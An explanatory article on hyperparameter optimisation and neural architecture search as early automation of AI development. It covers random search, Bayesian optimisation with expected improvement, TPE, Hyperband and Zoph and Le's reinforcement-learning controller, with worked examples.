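# Neural architecture search and hyperparameter optimisation as early automation of AI development

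## What does it mean to automate the design of a machine-learning system?

Hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) is the automated search for good training settings for a machine-learning model. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a good network structure. Both belong to automated machine learning (AutoML), a field that aims to have programs carry out the steps of building a model, from cleaning the data to choosing the final network. Versions of both HPO and NAS go back to the 1980s.

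Suppose a developer wants to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. She has 60,000 labelled examples and has decided to use a neural network, which is a stack of layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than the developer, sets the weights. It starts with random values. Then, many thousands of times, it runs some photographs through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

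Before training can start, she has to choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each shift. If it is too large, training never settles, and if it is too small, training is very slow. She also has to choose the batch size, which is the number of photographs used for each shift, and the number and type of layers in the network. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, while a fully connected layer links every input to every output. The training algorithm doesn't set any of these, and a bad choice for any one of them can ruin the result.

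### Weights, hyperparameters and architecture

All four of her choices are hyperparameters, settings fixed before or outside training. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them from weights by treating hyperparameters as an input to the learning algorithm and weights as its output. A network's architecture consists of its operations, their sizes and how they connect. Depth and layer type are therefore both architecture and hyperparameters, while learning rate and batch size are only hyperparameters.

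These settings matter more than they may seem to. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues classified Amazon reviews of electronics as positive or negative. They used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and tuned seven hyperparameters, including which word sequences to count and how strongly to penalise large weights. The tuned classifier reached 91.56% accuracy, while two convolutional networks, then the state of the art, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. When a paper reports that a new model beats an old one, part of the difference may therefore come from more thorough tuning of the new model.

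The developer also has to divide her data. She might train on 45,000 photographs, keep 5,000 as a validation set for comparing settings, and reserve the last 10,000 as a test set. She needs the validation set because a network can do well on its training photographs by memorising them. She needs the test set because, if she compares thousands of configurations on the same 5,000 photographs and keeps the best, the winner is probably good but its score is probably inflated by luck. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 90% and their measurement errors were independent, the best of about 3,000 would score about 91.5% by chance alone. Real candidates tend to misclassify the same photographs, so the effect is usually smaller. Only data that played no part in the choice gives a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy.

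### Two nested optimisations

Write w for the weights and λ for the hyperparameters. L_train is the error on the training data, including any penalty that training applies, and L_val is the error on the validation data. The developer's problem is then:

choose λ to minimise L_val(w\*(λ), λ), where w\*(λ) is the w that minimises L_train(w, λ).

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the best weights for fixed settings. The outer problem is the search over settings. Evaluating a single λ requires solving the whole inner problem first.

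Franceschi and colleagues use logistic regression to show why training should not pick the hyperparameters along with the weights. One hyperparameter is the strength of the penalty on large weights, which could lie anywhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. The penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely, but it can only add to the training objective, so an algorithm that minimised this objective over weights and penalty strength together would choose 10⁻⁵ whatever the data. The penalty would then do almost nothing. The outer problem, choosing the hyperparameters, therefore needs data separate from the data used to train the weights.

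The search for a design can also use a different measure from training. Training requires a smooth error function, but the developer may care about the share of photographs the network gets wrong or the memory it takes up on a phone. Bischl and colleagues call the training measure the inner loss and the search measure the outer loss.

The outer problem is hard for several reasons. The first is that evaluating each candidate can take a lot of computing time. In a modest example from Franceschi and colleagues, training ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 takes more than two hours on a basic rented cloud machine, and this gives the validation score of only one candidate.

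The number is also noisy. Training starts from random weights and takes the photographs in random order, so two runs with identical settings give different scores. If one learning rate beats another by a tenth of a percentage point, the developer can't tell from one run of each whether it is really better.

The designer usually has no gradient to guide the search, and this is arguably the difficulty that shapes the field most.

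During training, calculus gives the direction of improvement for millions of weights at once, which is why training works. The search over architectures and settings mostly gets a single score at the end of each training run, with no indication of what to change. Some choices, such as the number of layers or whether a layer is convolutional or fully connected, are discrete, so the validation score has no gradient with respect to them. A gradient is sometimes obtainable for continuous settings such as the penalty strength, but this requires extra assumptions and access to the inside of the training algorithm. Most methods instead treat training as a black box, using only the settings they put in and the score that comes out.

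Trying every combination of settings quickly becomes impractical. Suppose the developer adds the penalty strength to her four choices and allows five values for each of the five settings. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 3,125, combinations. At two hours a run, testing them all takes 6,250 hours, about 260 days on one machine. A sixth setting with five values raises the total to 15,625 runs and more than three and a half years. Renting more machines shortens the wait but doesn't lower the total cost, and repeating every run three times to average out the noise triples that cost. Even then, she has tried only five learning rates, and the best one may lie between two of them.

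For this reason, practitioners rarely look for the true optimum. Franceschi and colleagues say the usual aim is to find "reasonably good" configurations as quickly as possible, which can still take days of computing.

### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) classifies NAS methods by three criteria, which work just as well for HPO.

The search space is the set of candidates available to the search. For the developer, it is her list of settings with their permitted values. A small space based on existing knowledge is quick to search, but Elsken and colleagues point out that it carries a human bias and may rule out building blocks that nobody has thought of yet. Some exclusions look harmless. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati, 2019) describes an early search space that left out every network starting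 with a pooling layer, which shrinks the image. Its designers considered such networks plainly poor and were very likely right, but the search could not test their judgement.

The search strategy is the rule that picks the next candidate to test. It has to balance trying variations on the best candidate so far against exploring regions with no results yet. The search can get stuck with a mediocre family of candidates if it narrows too early, but exploring without ever narrowing wastes compute that could be used to improve the best candidates.

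Performance estimation is how the search scores a candidate. The simplest method is to train the candidate fully and measure its performance on validation data, but this also takes the most compute. A proxy that uses less compute, such as a shortened training run, allows many more trials but may rank the candidates wrongly.

The three parts are not always separate. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Architecture Search* that one large family of NAS methods trains a single big network containing all the candidates, and chooses and scores them in the same process.

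NAS is a special case of HPO. If λ contains only the settings that describe the architecture, and the learning rate and all other settings are fixed, the nested formula above is the formula for NAS. White and colleagues give nearly the same expression, with an architecture a in place of λ.

In practice, the two fields use different methods because their search spaces differ. In a typical HPO problem, most settings are independent, so any learning rate can go with any batch size. Architectures are graphs, and their settings depend on each other. For example, the width of the ninth layer matters only if the network has at least nine layers. Common NAS search spaces hold from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰ candidates, according to White and colleagues, and almost all the choices are discrete. The candidates also resemble one another, so a search can reuse weights from one network in the next,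 which has no obvious counterpart in tuning a learning rate. The boundary between the fields is still blurry, since much of the literature uses "NAS" for a search that varies only the depth and width of a fixed design, though White and colleagues concede that one could equally call it hyperparameter tuning.

### A short history

The oldest ideas in this field come from statistics. Franceschi and colleagues trace exhaustive grid search to Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1930s, and random search to a 1958 paper on optimisation. Neither method was connected to neural networks at the time.

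Automated network design began in the late 1980s with neuroevolution, which loosely imitates natural selection by keeping the better networks, altering them at random and testing the results. Harp, Samad and Guha (1989) built a prototype, NeuroGENESYS, and tested it on small problems. It used a genetic algorithm to set a network's overall architecture, connections and learning-rule parameters, and backpropagation, still the standard way to compute weight changes, to train the network. In today's terms, it did NAS and HPO together.

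For the next two decades most people still tuned by hand, and they had a decent reason. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra et al., 2011) observed that tuning had traditionally been "the job of humans" because humans do well when only a few trials are possible. Computer clusters and graphics processors had since made many trials practical, and the paper reported that algorithms then found better settings than people did. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that random trials use computing time more efficiently than a grid, and *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) reported tuning that surpassed human experts by using a statistical model to choose each trial. Yet as late as 2021, Bischl and colleagues complained that practitioners used the more sophisticated methods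 less than they should, and suspected that many doubted the methods were worth the effort of learning.

Research on neural architecture search (NAS) grew rapidly after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to design others. According to Elsken and colleagues, the search used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. Much of the work that followed tried to reduce the computation required. White and colleagues report that over 1,000 NAS papers have been released since 2020.

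Researchers began using language models to automate machine-learning design in about 2023. That year, Angelica Chen, David Dohan and David So published EvoPrompting, which applied language models to architecture search at the level of program code, and Qian Huang and colleagues introduced MLAgentBench, which tests language-model agents on machine-learning experiments. By July 2026, there were also papers on agents for architecture search, such as *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), and for hyperparameter optimisation, such as *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that tune hyperparameters one trial after another.

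### In what sense is this AI automating AI?

Whether automated design counts as AI developing AI depends on the search method. Zoph and Le used a neural network to propose designs, and trained it with a reward based on how well those designs scored on validation data. This is literally AI developing AI, as it is when a language model proposes the next experiment. Snoek and colleagues used a statistical optimiser, which fits a curve with error bars to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. This can be called machine learning, though few people would see it as an artificial researcher. Random search picks settings at random and learns nothing from one trial to the next, and nobody would call it AI.

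All of these methods replace a developer's trial and error. They therefore all fit the looser sense of the phrase, in which a program takes over part of the work of people who build AI, however simple the program is. Bischl and colleagues describe manual trial and error as slow, error-prone, somewhat biased and impossible to reproduce, so even a crude replacement can be worth having.

Tuning automates only part of the design of a machine-learning system. Bischl and colleagues define a tuner as a function that takes a dataset, a learning algorithm, a search space and a performance measure, and returns a configuration. In the classical methods, people supply all four inputs, and their choices can matter a great deal. In their sentiment experiment, Yogatama's group made the text features searchable, where other researchers had fixed them in advance. Franceschi and colleagues attribute part of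 the experiment's success to that decision, which the group made before the optimiser ran its first trial.

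## How does a program choose the next training settings to try?

Once a developer has chosen a search space and a validation measure, a program can run the trials. The simplest programs choose the settings for every trial in advance. Others use the scores so far to pick the next settings, or to stop unpromising runs early and free computing time for others.

### Grid search and random search

Grid search covers the space evenly by testing every combination of a few values per setting, while random search draws each setting's value independently from its range. Bergstra and Bengio explained that random search makes better use of computing time because only a few settings have much effect on the result, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

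Suppose a developer can run nine trials to tune the learning rate, which matters a great deal, and the penalty on large weights, which hardly matters on her data. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, each with three penalty strengths, so six of the nine runs add almost no information. Nine random draws leave uneven gaps between the combinations tested, but they test nine different learning rates. If she adds a second setting that hardly matters, the grid needs 27 runs and still tests only three learning rates, while 27 random draws test 27.

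Bergstra and Bengio tested whether real problems look like this on eight small image datasets, such as handwritten digits on distracting backgrounds. Larochelle and colleagues had tuned simple neural networks on the same datasets in 2007, using grids of about 100 trials on average. Random search over seven settings matched or beat those grids with eight trials. Bergstra and Bengio then fitted a statistical model to their results to estimate how much each setting mattered. Between one and four of the seven mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate was always among them, but the others varied between datasets, so a developer with new data can't know in advance which settings to leave out of her grid.

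Random search also comes with a simple guarantee. If good configurations fill a fraction v of the search space, the chance that T independent draws all miss them is (1 − v)^T. For the best 5% of the space and 60 draws, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954.

The formula does not include the number of settings, so 60 draws are enough whether there are two settings or thirty. But the best 5% of a badly chosen search space may be mediocre. Reaching the best 1% with the same confidence takes 299 draws, and if only one configuration in a thousand is very good, 60 draws have about a 6% chance of finding one.

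Random search never uses early results to choose later trials. Bergstra and Bengio ran into this limit when they tried it on deep belief networks, an older kind of multi-layer network, with up to 32 settings. An expert had tuned these networks by hand and with small grids, using early results to choose later trials and averaging 41 trials per dataset. With 128 trials, random search found a better network on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three.

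Still, ignoring the results has practical advantages. A developer with 60 machines can run all 60 trials at once, stop at any time, or add more trials later without redesigning anything.

### Bayesian optimisation

The statistical optimiser that Snoek and colleagues used is an example of Bayesian optimisation. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, sets out the usual loop:

1. Test a few configurations, often random ones.
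2. Fit a model, nearly always a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far.
3. Use the model to rate untested configurations, and find the one with the highest rating.
4. Train a network with that configuration, record its score, and go back to step 2.

A Gaussian process predicts the score of an untested configuration as a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It assumes that similar configurations get similar scores. A function called the kernel turns the distance between two configurations into a correlation between their scores, which is close to 1 when the distance is small and falls towards 0 as it grows.

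The calculation requires matrix algebra when there are many trials, but it is easy to follow with one. Suppose the model initially predicts 0.85 for every configuration, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the first trial scores 0.90. If we ignore noise, a candidate whose correlation with the tested configuration is ρ now has a mean of 0.85 + 0.05ρ and a standard deviation of 0.04 × √(1 − ρ²). For a near neighbour with ρ = 0.9, this gives 0.895 and 0.017. For a distant candidate with ρ = 0.1, it gives 0.855 and 0.040, so the trial barely changes the prediction.

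The program now needs a rule for weighing a high prediction against a large uncertainty. The most common rule is expected improvement (EI). Let f\* be the best score so far. If a candidate turns out to score f, the improvement is f − f\* when that is positive and zero otherwise, since the developer can always keep her old best. EI is the average of this improvement over the candidate's bell curve, and it has a closed form:

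EI = (μ − f\*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f\*)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. A higher mean or a larger uncertainty raises EI.

Take f\* = 0.90 and two candidates:

| Candidate | μ | σ | z | Chance of beating 0.90 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.905 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 84% | 0.0054 |
| B | 0.890 | 0.030 | −0.33 | 37% | 0.0076 |

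The program tests B, although B's predicted score is below the current best and B will probably not beat it. If B does beat it, the gain will be about 0.02 on average, compared with about 0.006 for A, and this difference more than makes up for B's lower chance of success. A rule that maximised the probability of improvement would choose A and tend to use its trials on small, likely gains near the current best.

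Finding the candidate with the highest EI is also an optimisation problem, but evaluating the formula takes a tiny fraction of a second, while training a network may take hours. EI accounts only for the next trial. Frazier notes that it picks the best trial when only one remains, but that the best plan for many remaining trials is too hard to compute exactly.

Snoek and colleagues adapted this method to machine learning in several ways. They replaced the usual kernel, which assumes an unrealistically smooth relation between settings and scores, with one that assumes less smoothness. They also divided EI by the predicted training time, so that the program chose the quicker of two experiments with equal EI. To use several machines at once, they averaged EI over the plausible results of runs that had not yet finished.

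The best-known result from Snoek's group came from tuning nine settings of a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The program's settings gave a test error of 14.98%, compared with 18% for settings chosen by a human expert. The exact size of that gain is doubtful, because Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) write in *Hyperband* that they could not reproduce the result, even with the settings Snoek's group sent them. Their own automated search reached 17.0% with the same architecture, which beats the expert by one percentage point instead of three.

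### Other models of the results

A Gaussian process is best suited to problems where every setting is a number on a continuous scale, and less suited to those where some settings are choices from a list or depend on other settings.

*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). TPE compares the settings that gave good scores with those that gave bad ones, whereas a Gaussian process predicts the score from the settings. TPE sorts the trials by score and splits them, for example into the best 15% and the rest. It then estimates one density, ℓ(x), for the settings of the good trials and another, g(x), for those of the rest. For a continuous setting, it builds each density by placing a small bell curve on each tested value in the group and adding the curves up.

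Suppose that 40 trials leave six in the good group. Near a learning rate of 0.01, ℓ might be 3 and g might be 0.5, a ratio of 6. Near a learning rate of 1, ℓ might be 0.2 and g might be 2, a ratio of 0.1. Under TPE's assumptions, with γ for the share of trials in the good group, EI is proportional to

1 / (γ + (1 − γ) g(x)/ℓ(x)),

so the candidate with the highest ratio ℓ/g also has the highest EI. In the original experiments the program drew 100 candidates from ℓ and tested the one with the best ratio. The "tree" in the name refers to settings that depend on others: TPE considers the width of a third layer only for networks that have one.

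After 200 trials, TPE needed only about 10 seconds to propose the next configuration, while a Gaussian process needed about 150. TPE also did well on the two deep-belief-network problems that had been hardest for random search. On one, judging whether a white shape is convex, the best network from TPE had a test error of 14.1%, against 16.7% for the Gaussian process, 18.6% for the expert and 19.0% for random search. TPE also came first on the other problem, rotated digits on photographic backgrounds. The comparison slightly favoured TPE, however, because the experimenters let it move beyond the initial ranges and kept the other two programs inside them.

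The original version of TPE estimates its densities one setting at a time, so it can miss a learning rate that works well only with a particular batch size.

SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration) keeps the Bayesian loop but replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the past trials by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the learning rate is below 0.01, and predicts that a candidate will get the average score of the group it falls into. The trees are trained on different random samples of the trials, so their predictions differ somewhat. SMAC uses the mean of these predictions as μ and their spread to estimate σ. Yes-or-no questions work as well for a choice from a list as for a number, so SMAC suits search spaces that mix the two. The uncertainty estimate is rough. In a region with no trials, the trees may give similar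 predictions only because they are all extending the same few distant results.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a cloud of promising configurations instead of a model that predicts scores. The mean is the centre of the cloud, the step size sets its overall width, and the covariance matrix sets its shape. In each round, the program draws a batch of candidates from the cloud, tests and ranks them, and moves the mean towards the better ones. It increases the step size if successive moves keep pointing the same way and reduces it if they cancel out. It also stretches the cloud in directions that have produced good candidates. For instance, if high learning rates work well only with large batches, the cloud becomes a tilted ellipse along which learning rate and batch size rise together.

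CMA-ES needs settings that can be increased or decreased by small amounts, so it is poorly suited to choices from a list. It also has to estimate a covariance matrix, which has 105 separate entries for 14 settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested it on a problem of that size in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, which also tested language models as tuners. Each method tuned a small language model for 24 hours in five-minute runs, and the researchers ran each search with three random seeds. CMA-ES completed more than 300 trials per search and performed well on average, but its final scores varied about twice as much between seeds as TPE's did.

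### Stopping bad runs early

All of these methods can reduce the number of trials needed by choosing them better. A program can also use less computation on each bad trial by stopping it early. Experienced developers usually stop a run if it is going badly after a few minutes, and successive halving automates this with a fixed schedule.

Suppose a full training run takes 81 epochs, where an epoch is one pass over the training data. The program draws 81 random configurations, trains each for one epoch and keeps the best third. It then repeats this with three times as much training for each survivor:

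| Configurations | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search costs 405 epochs. Training all 81 configurations in full would cost 81 × 81 = 6,561, about 16 times as many. If the program saves each network and resumes its training instead of starting again, the cost falls further, to 297 epochs. (The name comes from an earlier version that kept half the candidates in each round.)

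The method assumes that early scores roughly predict final ones. It fails when a configuration improves slowly at first but would end up best. For example, a low learning rate often scores poorly after one epoch and very well after 81, but the program discards it long before then. Lisha Li and colleagues state the condition precisely. If two configurations will end with validation errors of 8% and 9%, the program can be sure of ranking them correctly only once each error is within half a percentage point, or half the final gap, of its final value. Configurations that improve slowly or have similar final errors therefore need longer runs, so the budget covers fewer candidates.

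The developer rarely knows in advance how early she can safely stop a training run. Hyperband, proposed by Lisha Li's group, therefore runs successive halving several times, each time training configurations for longer before dropping any. In the 81-epoch example it runs five schedules. The one in the table drops configurations earliest. The next three start with 27 configurations at 3 epochs each, 9 at 9 epochs and 6 at 27. The last trains 5 configurations for the full 81 epochs, which is plain random search. A configuration that improves slowly and would be dropped in the first schedule still has a chance if it is sampled in a later one.

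Running several schedules takes up to about five times as much computation as running one. *DEHB* (2021) notes that Hyperband is provably at most a constant factor slower than random search, however misleading the early scores are. In Lisha Li's experiments on three image datasets, Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times faster than random search. On two of the datasets, the schedule with the most aggressive early stopping did even better on its own. On the third, which contained photographs of house numbers, a version of SMAC with early stopping overtook Hyperband.

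Hyperband still draws its configurations at random, without using the results of earlier ones, so a model-based search can overtake it given enough time. BOHB, a later hybrid, replaces most of the random draws with proposals from a model similar to TPE. The evidence that this improves on Hyperband is mixed. Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) report in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* that plain successive halving beat BOHB in their tests.

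ASHA, an asynchronous version of successive halving, was designed mainly for searches that use hundreds of machines. Successive halving can't choose the best 27 of 81 runs until all 81 have finished, so one slow machine holds up the rest. ASHA doesn't wait for the whole round to finish. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program checks whether any configuration is in the top third of those that have finished its round so far. If so, that configuration moves up to the next round. If not, the machine starts a new random one.

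In a smaller search with nine configurations and a limit of nine epochs each, one machine needs 27 epochs of training. With nine machines, ASHA can deliver a fully trained network in the time of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 epochs, or 9 if it resumes saved runs. However, it promotes some configurations too soon, because they looked good only compared with the few that had finished by then. Liam Li and colleagues estimate that ASHA makes about √n such mistakes among n configurations in the first round. That is 10 in 100 but only 100 in 10,000, so the mistakes matter less as the search grows.

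### Changing settings during training

The methods so far use one configuration for the whole of each run, but the best setting may change during training. A large learning rate helps a network improve quickly at first, and a smaller one helps it settle later. Developers often write schedules for such changes by hand.

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, searches for a schedule of settings while the networks are training. A group of networks, perhaps 20, starts with different random settings. At regular intervals the program compares their validation scores. It replaces the weights and settings of a network near the bottom with those of one near the top, then changes the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training. At the end the developer has a trained network and a record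 of the settings that produced it, which may have changed dozens of times. Franceschi and colleagues point out that changing the settings during training distinguishes the method from searches that hold them fixed throughout a run.

Copying weights means no network has to restart from scratch, so the search takes about as long as one training run if the developer has enough machines to train the whole group at once. But the method suits tuning learning rates and penalties much better than architecture, because weights from a ten-layer network don't fit into a twelve-layer one.

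Population-based training also favours short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score at once but slows later progress, so networks that lower it too early can replace the others. Successive halving makes a similar mistake when it drops slow starters, but population-based training can make it at every comparison. Liam Li and colleagues add that the method has no theoretical guarantee and that the user has to choose how aggressively it replaces weak networks, which is itself a hyperparameter.

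### Where the methods break down

Most of these methods work poorly when there are many settings. Frazier puts the practical limit for standard Bayesian optimisation at about 20. Twenty settings with only two values each give more than a million combinations, and a few hundred trials leave most of them far from anything tested. The Gaussian process's predictions are about equally uncertain almost everywhere, so EI is similar for most candidates. Lisha Li and colleagues cite evidence that standard Bayesian optimisation does about as well as random search on such problems.

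Searching with a model can also do worse than random search. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* warns that a model with bad assumptions can be arbitrarily bad, and that even an apparently good one can lead the search to a local optimum, a configuration that beats its neighbours but not the best ones elsewhere. Random search avoids these risks because it uses no model. If only a few settings matter, including the others doesn't increase the number of trials it needs. But each additional setting that does matter shrinks the best region, so random search needs far more trials to find it.

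Noise does most harm when a method treats a single score as exact. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) explains that the derivation of EI assumed noiseless trials. With noise, the record f\*, against which the program measures every candidate, is probably a lucky score. A Gaussian process can allow for noise, but according to Frazier almost all work assumes the same amount of noise at every setting. In practice some settings give much more erratic results than others. A developer who can estimate the noise in each trial can give that estimate to the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues did this in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), when they tested settings of the Go program over only 50 games each. Successive halving cannot correct for noise in this way, because it never returns to a configuration that an unlucky score has eliminated.

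Crashed runs raise a different problem because they produce no score. Random search can ignore them, but a program that learns from past trials has to record something, and what it should record depends on why the run crashed. If the network was too large for the machine's memory, a bad score is appropriate because the program needs to learn to avoid such networks. But if the machine lost power, a bad score would wrongly steer the program away from settings that may be fine.

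Ferreira and colleagues had many crashes of this second kind. They gave every run that ran out of memory a score of 100, where ordinary runs scored about 1 and lower was better. Random search crashed in 56% of its trials, SMAC in 36%, CMA-ES in 16% and TPE in 11%. Such an extreme penalty suits TPE and CMA-ES because they use only the order of the results, so a score of 100 just ranks as the worst. It would suit a plain Gaussian process less well, because it fits a smooth curve, which would have to climb from 1 to 100 between neighbouring configurations.

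Badly chosen ranges are perhaps the most common failure, and the hardest for the program to detect. A range's scale matters as well as its endpoints. If the learning rate can range from 0.001 to 10, uniform draws put 90% of the trials above 1, where training often breaks down. Bergstra and Bengio drew the logarithm of the learning rate uniformly instead, which puts as many trials between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10.

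No search rule can find the best value if it lies outside the range being searched. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Snoek and colleagues, the program settled on a learning rate about 100 times smaller than the expert's, which a narrow range around the expert's value would have excluded. A developer who sees her best results at the edge of a range will usually widen it, but a standard optimiser won't. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (July 2026), Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues still called Bayesian optimisation the standard tool for costly experiments, but pointed out that people fix its bounds and the rules for changing them before the first trial. In Ferreira's study too, the researchers set the ranges by hand, although a script had picked out the 14 settings from the training code.

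## How can a program design a neural network?

The methods in the last section tune a fixed list of settings. An architecture doesn't fit easily into such a list, because a deeper network has more layers to describe and each layer can connect to any earlier one. Zoph and Le instead described an architecture as a string of choices, which can be as long as the architecture requires, and trained a neural network to generate these strings.

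### A network that writes networks

Zoph and Le called the string-writing network the controller. It is a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier items. In the CIFAR-10 search, the controller made three choices for each convolutional layer: the height of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), their width (the same four values) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). For each choice, it gives every option a probability and randomly draws one according to those probabilities. The selected option becomes an input to the next choice, so a filter's height can influence its width, and the first layer can influence the tenth.

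The controller also decides which earlier layers feed into each new one. A link that bypasses the layers in between is called a skip connection, which human designers were already using in the best image networks of the time. Some of the resulting strings describe networks that can't run, so Zoph and Le wrote simple repair rules. If a layer has no input, for example, it receives the original image.

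Each layer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible settings, so a 15-layer network has 64^15, or about 10²⁷. Each of the 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs of layers may or may not be joined by a skip connection, which multiplies the total by 2^105, to about 5 × 10⁵⁸. In some runs the controller also chose the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves at each step, from three values. For L layers, *Improving the sample-efficiency of neural architecture search with reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the size of that larger space as (4 × 4 × 4 × 3)^L × 2^(L(L−1)/2).

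Zoph and Le's search tested 12,800 architectures, a negligible fraction of the possible ones. It could work only if lessons from one architecture also applied to others, for instance if tall filters near the end of the network tended to help regardless of the rest of the design.

To score an architecture, the program built the network and trained it for 50 epochs on 45,000 photographs. It measured accuracy on 5,000 others, then cubed the best value from the last five epochs to get the reward. Cubing gives more weight to improvements when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 94% raises the reward by 0.102, compared with 0.032 for going from 50% to 54%.

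### How the controller learns

The controller should come to write architectures with a high average reward. Write θ for its weights, P(a; θ) for the probability that it writes architecture a, and R(a) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is then

J(θ) = Σ P(a; θ) R(a), summed over all architectures.

Nobody can compute this sum, and R(a) has no usable gradient. But the probabilities do have a gradient, since the controller calculates them. REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the fact that the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. This gives

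∇J(θ) = Σ P(a; θ) R(a) ∇log P(a; θ).

The right-hand side is an average over the architectures that the controller writes, so a program can estimate it from a small batch of them. An architecture's probability is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices, so its logarithm is a sum over those choices. With m architectures in the batch and T choices in each, Zoph and Le's estimate is

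(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b).

The gradient term is the direction in which to shift the controller's weights to make choice aₜ more likely, given the choices before it. The factor Rₖ − b sets the size of the shift and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. Rₖ is the reward of the k-th architecture, and the baseline b is a running average of earlier results.

Suppose the controller gives each of the four filter heights a probability of 25% and draws a height of 5. The finished network's reward is 0.80, against a baseline of 0.75. The gradient of log P with respect to the controller's raw scores is 0.75 for height 5 and −0.25 for each of the other three heights. Multiplying by 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 gives 0.0375 and −0.0125, so height 5 becomes slightly more likely. If the reward had been 0.70, the signs would be reversed and height 5 would become less likely.

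Without the baseline, the controller would make height 5 more likely in both cases, though the increase would be slightly smaller after the bad result. The gradient estimate would still be unbiased, because ∇log P averages to zero over everything the controller might write, so subtracting a constant b from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient. But each batch's estimate would be much noisier, which matters when every sample requires training a network.

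The method is still wasteful because all the choices in an architecture get the same Rₖ − b. When a network does well, even its worst choices become more likely. It takes many networks to show that a certain filter height goes with lower rewards. Elsken and colleagues add that the controller receives no outside information between its first choice and its last, so they think it more natural to treat the whole string as a single action. This makes the problem a multi-armed bandit, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

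To collect enough samples, Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight networks at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). They started with six-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 samples, so the controller learned on small designs before large ones.

Baker, Gupta and colleagues at MIT published a similar idea at the same time in *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their program used Q-learning to estimate, for each possible next layer, how good the final network would be. It usually added the layer with the highest estimate, but sometimes added a random one to keep exploring.

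### What the first search found

After the search, Zoph and Le took the architecture with the best validation score and ran a small grid search over its training settings, including the learning rate. They then trained the best version fully and measured its error on the test photographs. They did this for several search spaces:

| Search space or later change | Layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
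| No choice of stride, no pooling | 15 | 5.50% |
| Controller also chooses strides | 20 | 6.01% |
| Two pooling layers at fixed positions, layers in blocks of three | 39 | 4.47% |
| The 39-layer network with 40 more filters in every layer | 39 | 3.65% |

People contributed a good deal to the headline result of 3.65% error. The researchers chose the positions of the pooling layers and grouped the other layers into blocks, so the controller had to describe only 13 blocks. After the search, they added the extra filters by hand, which lowered the error from 4.47% to 3.65%. The paper compares this result with two versions of DenseNet, a human-designed network in which every layer in a block feeds all the later ones. The 3.65% error was lower than one version's 3.74% but higher than the other's 3.46%. Zoph and Le call the second comparison inexact because that DenseNet used a space-saving type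 of layer that they had not used.

The 15-layer network gives some idea of what the controller had learned. It had many rectangular filters, and larger filters in its later layers. When Zoph and Le removed all its skip connections, the error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%. When they instead connected every layer to every other one, the error was 5.56%, which is close enough to the original 5.50% that the difference could be noise.

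A second search, on language, gave a stronger result. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the formula a language model uses to update its memory after each word. The standard cell was the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed by hand in 1997. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. A model with a perplexity of 62 is about as uncertain of the next word as if choosing among 62 equally likely words. The new cell also slightly improved Google's English–German translation system, even though engineers had tuned the system's settings for LSTMs.

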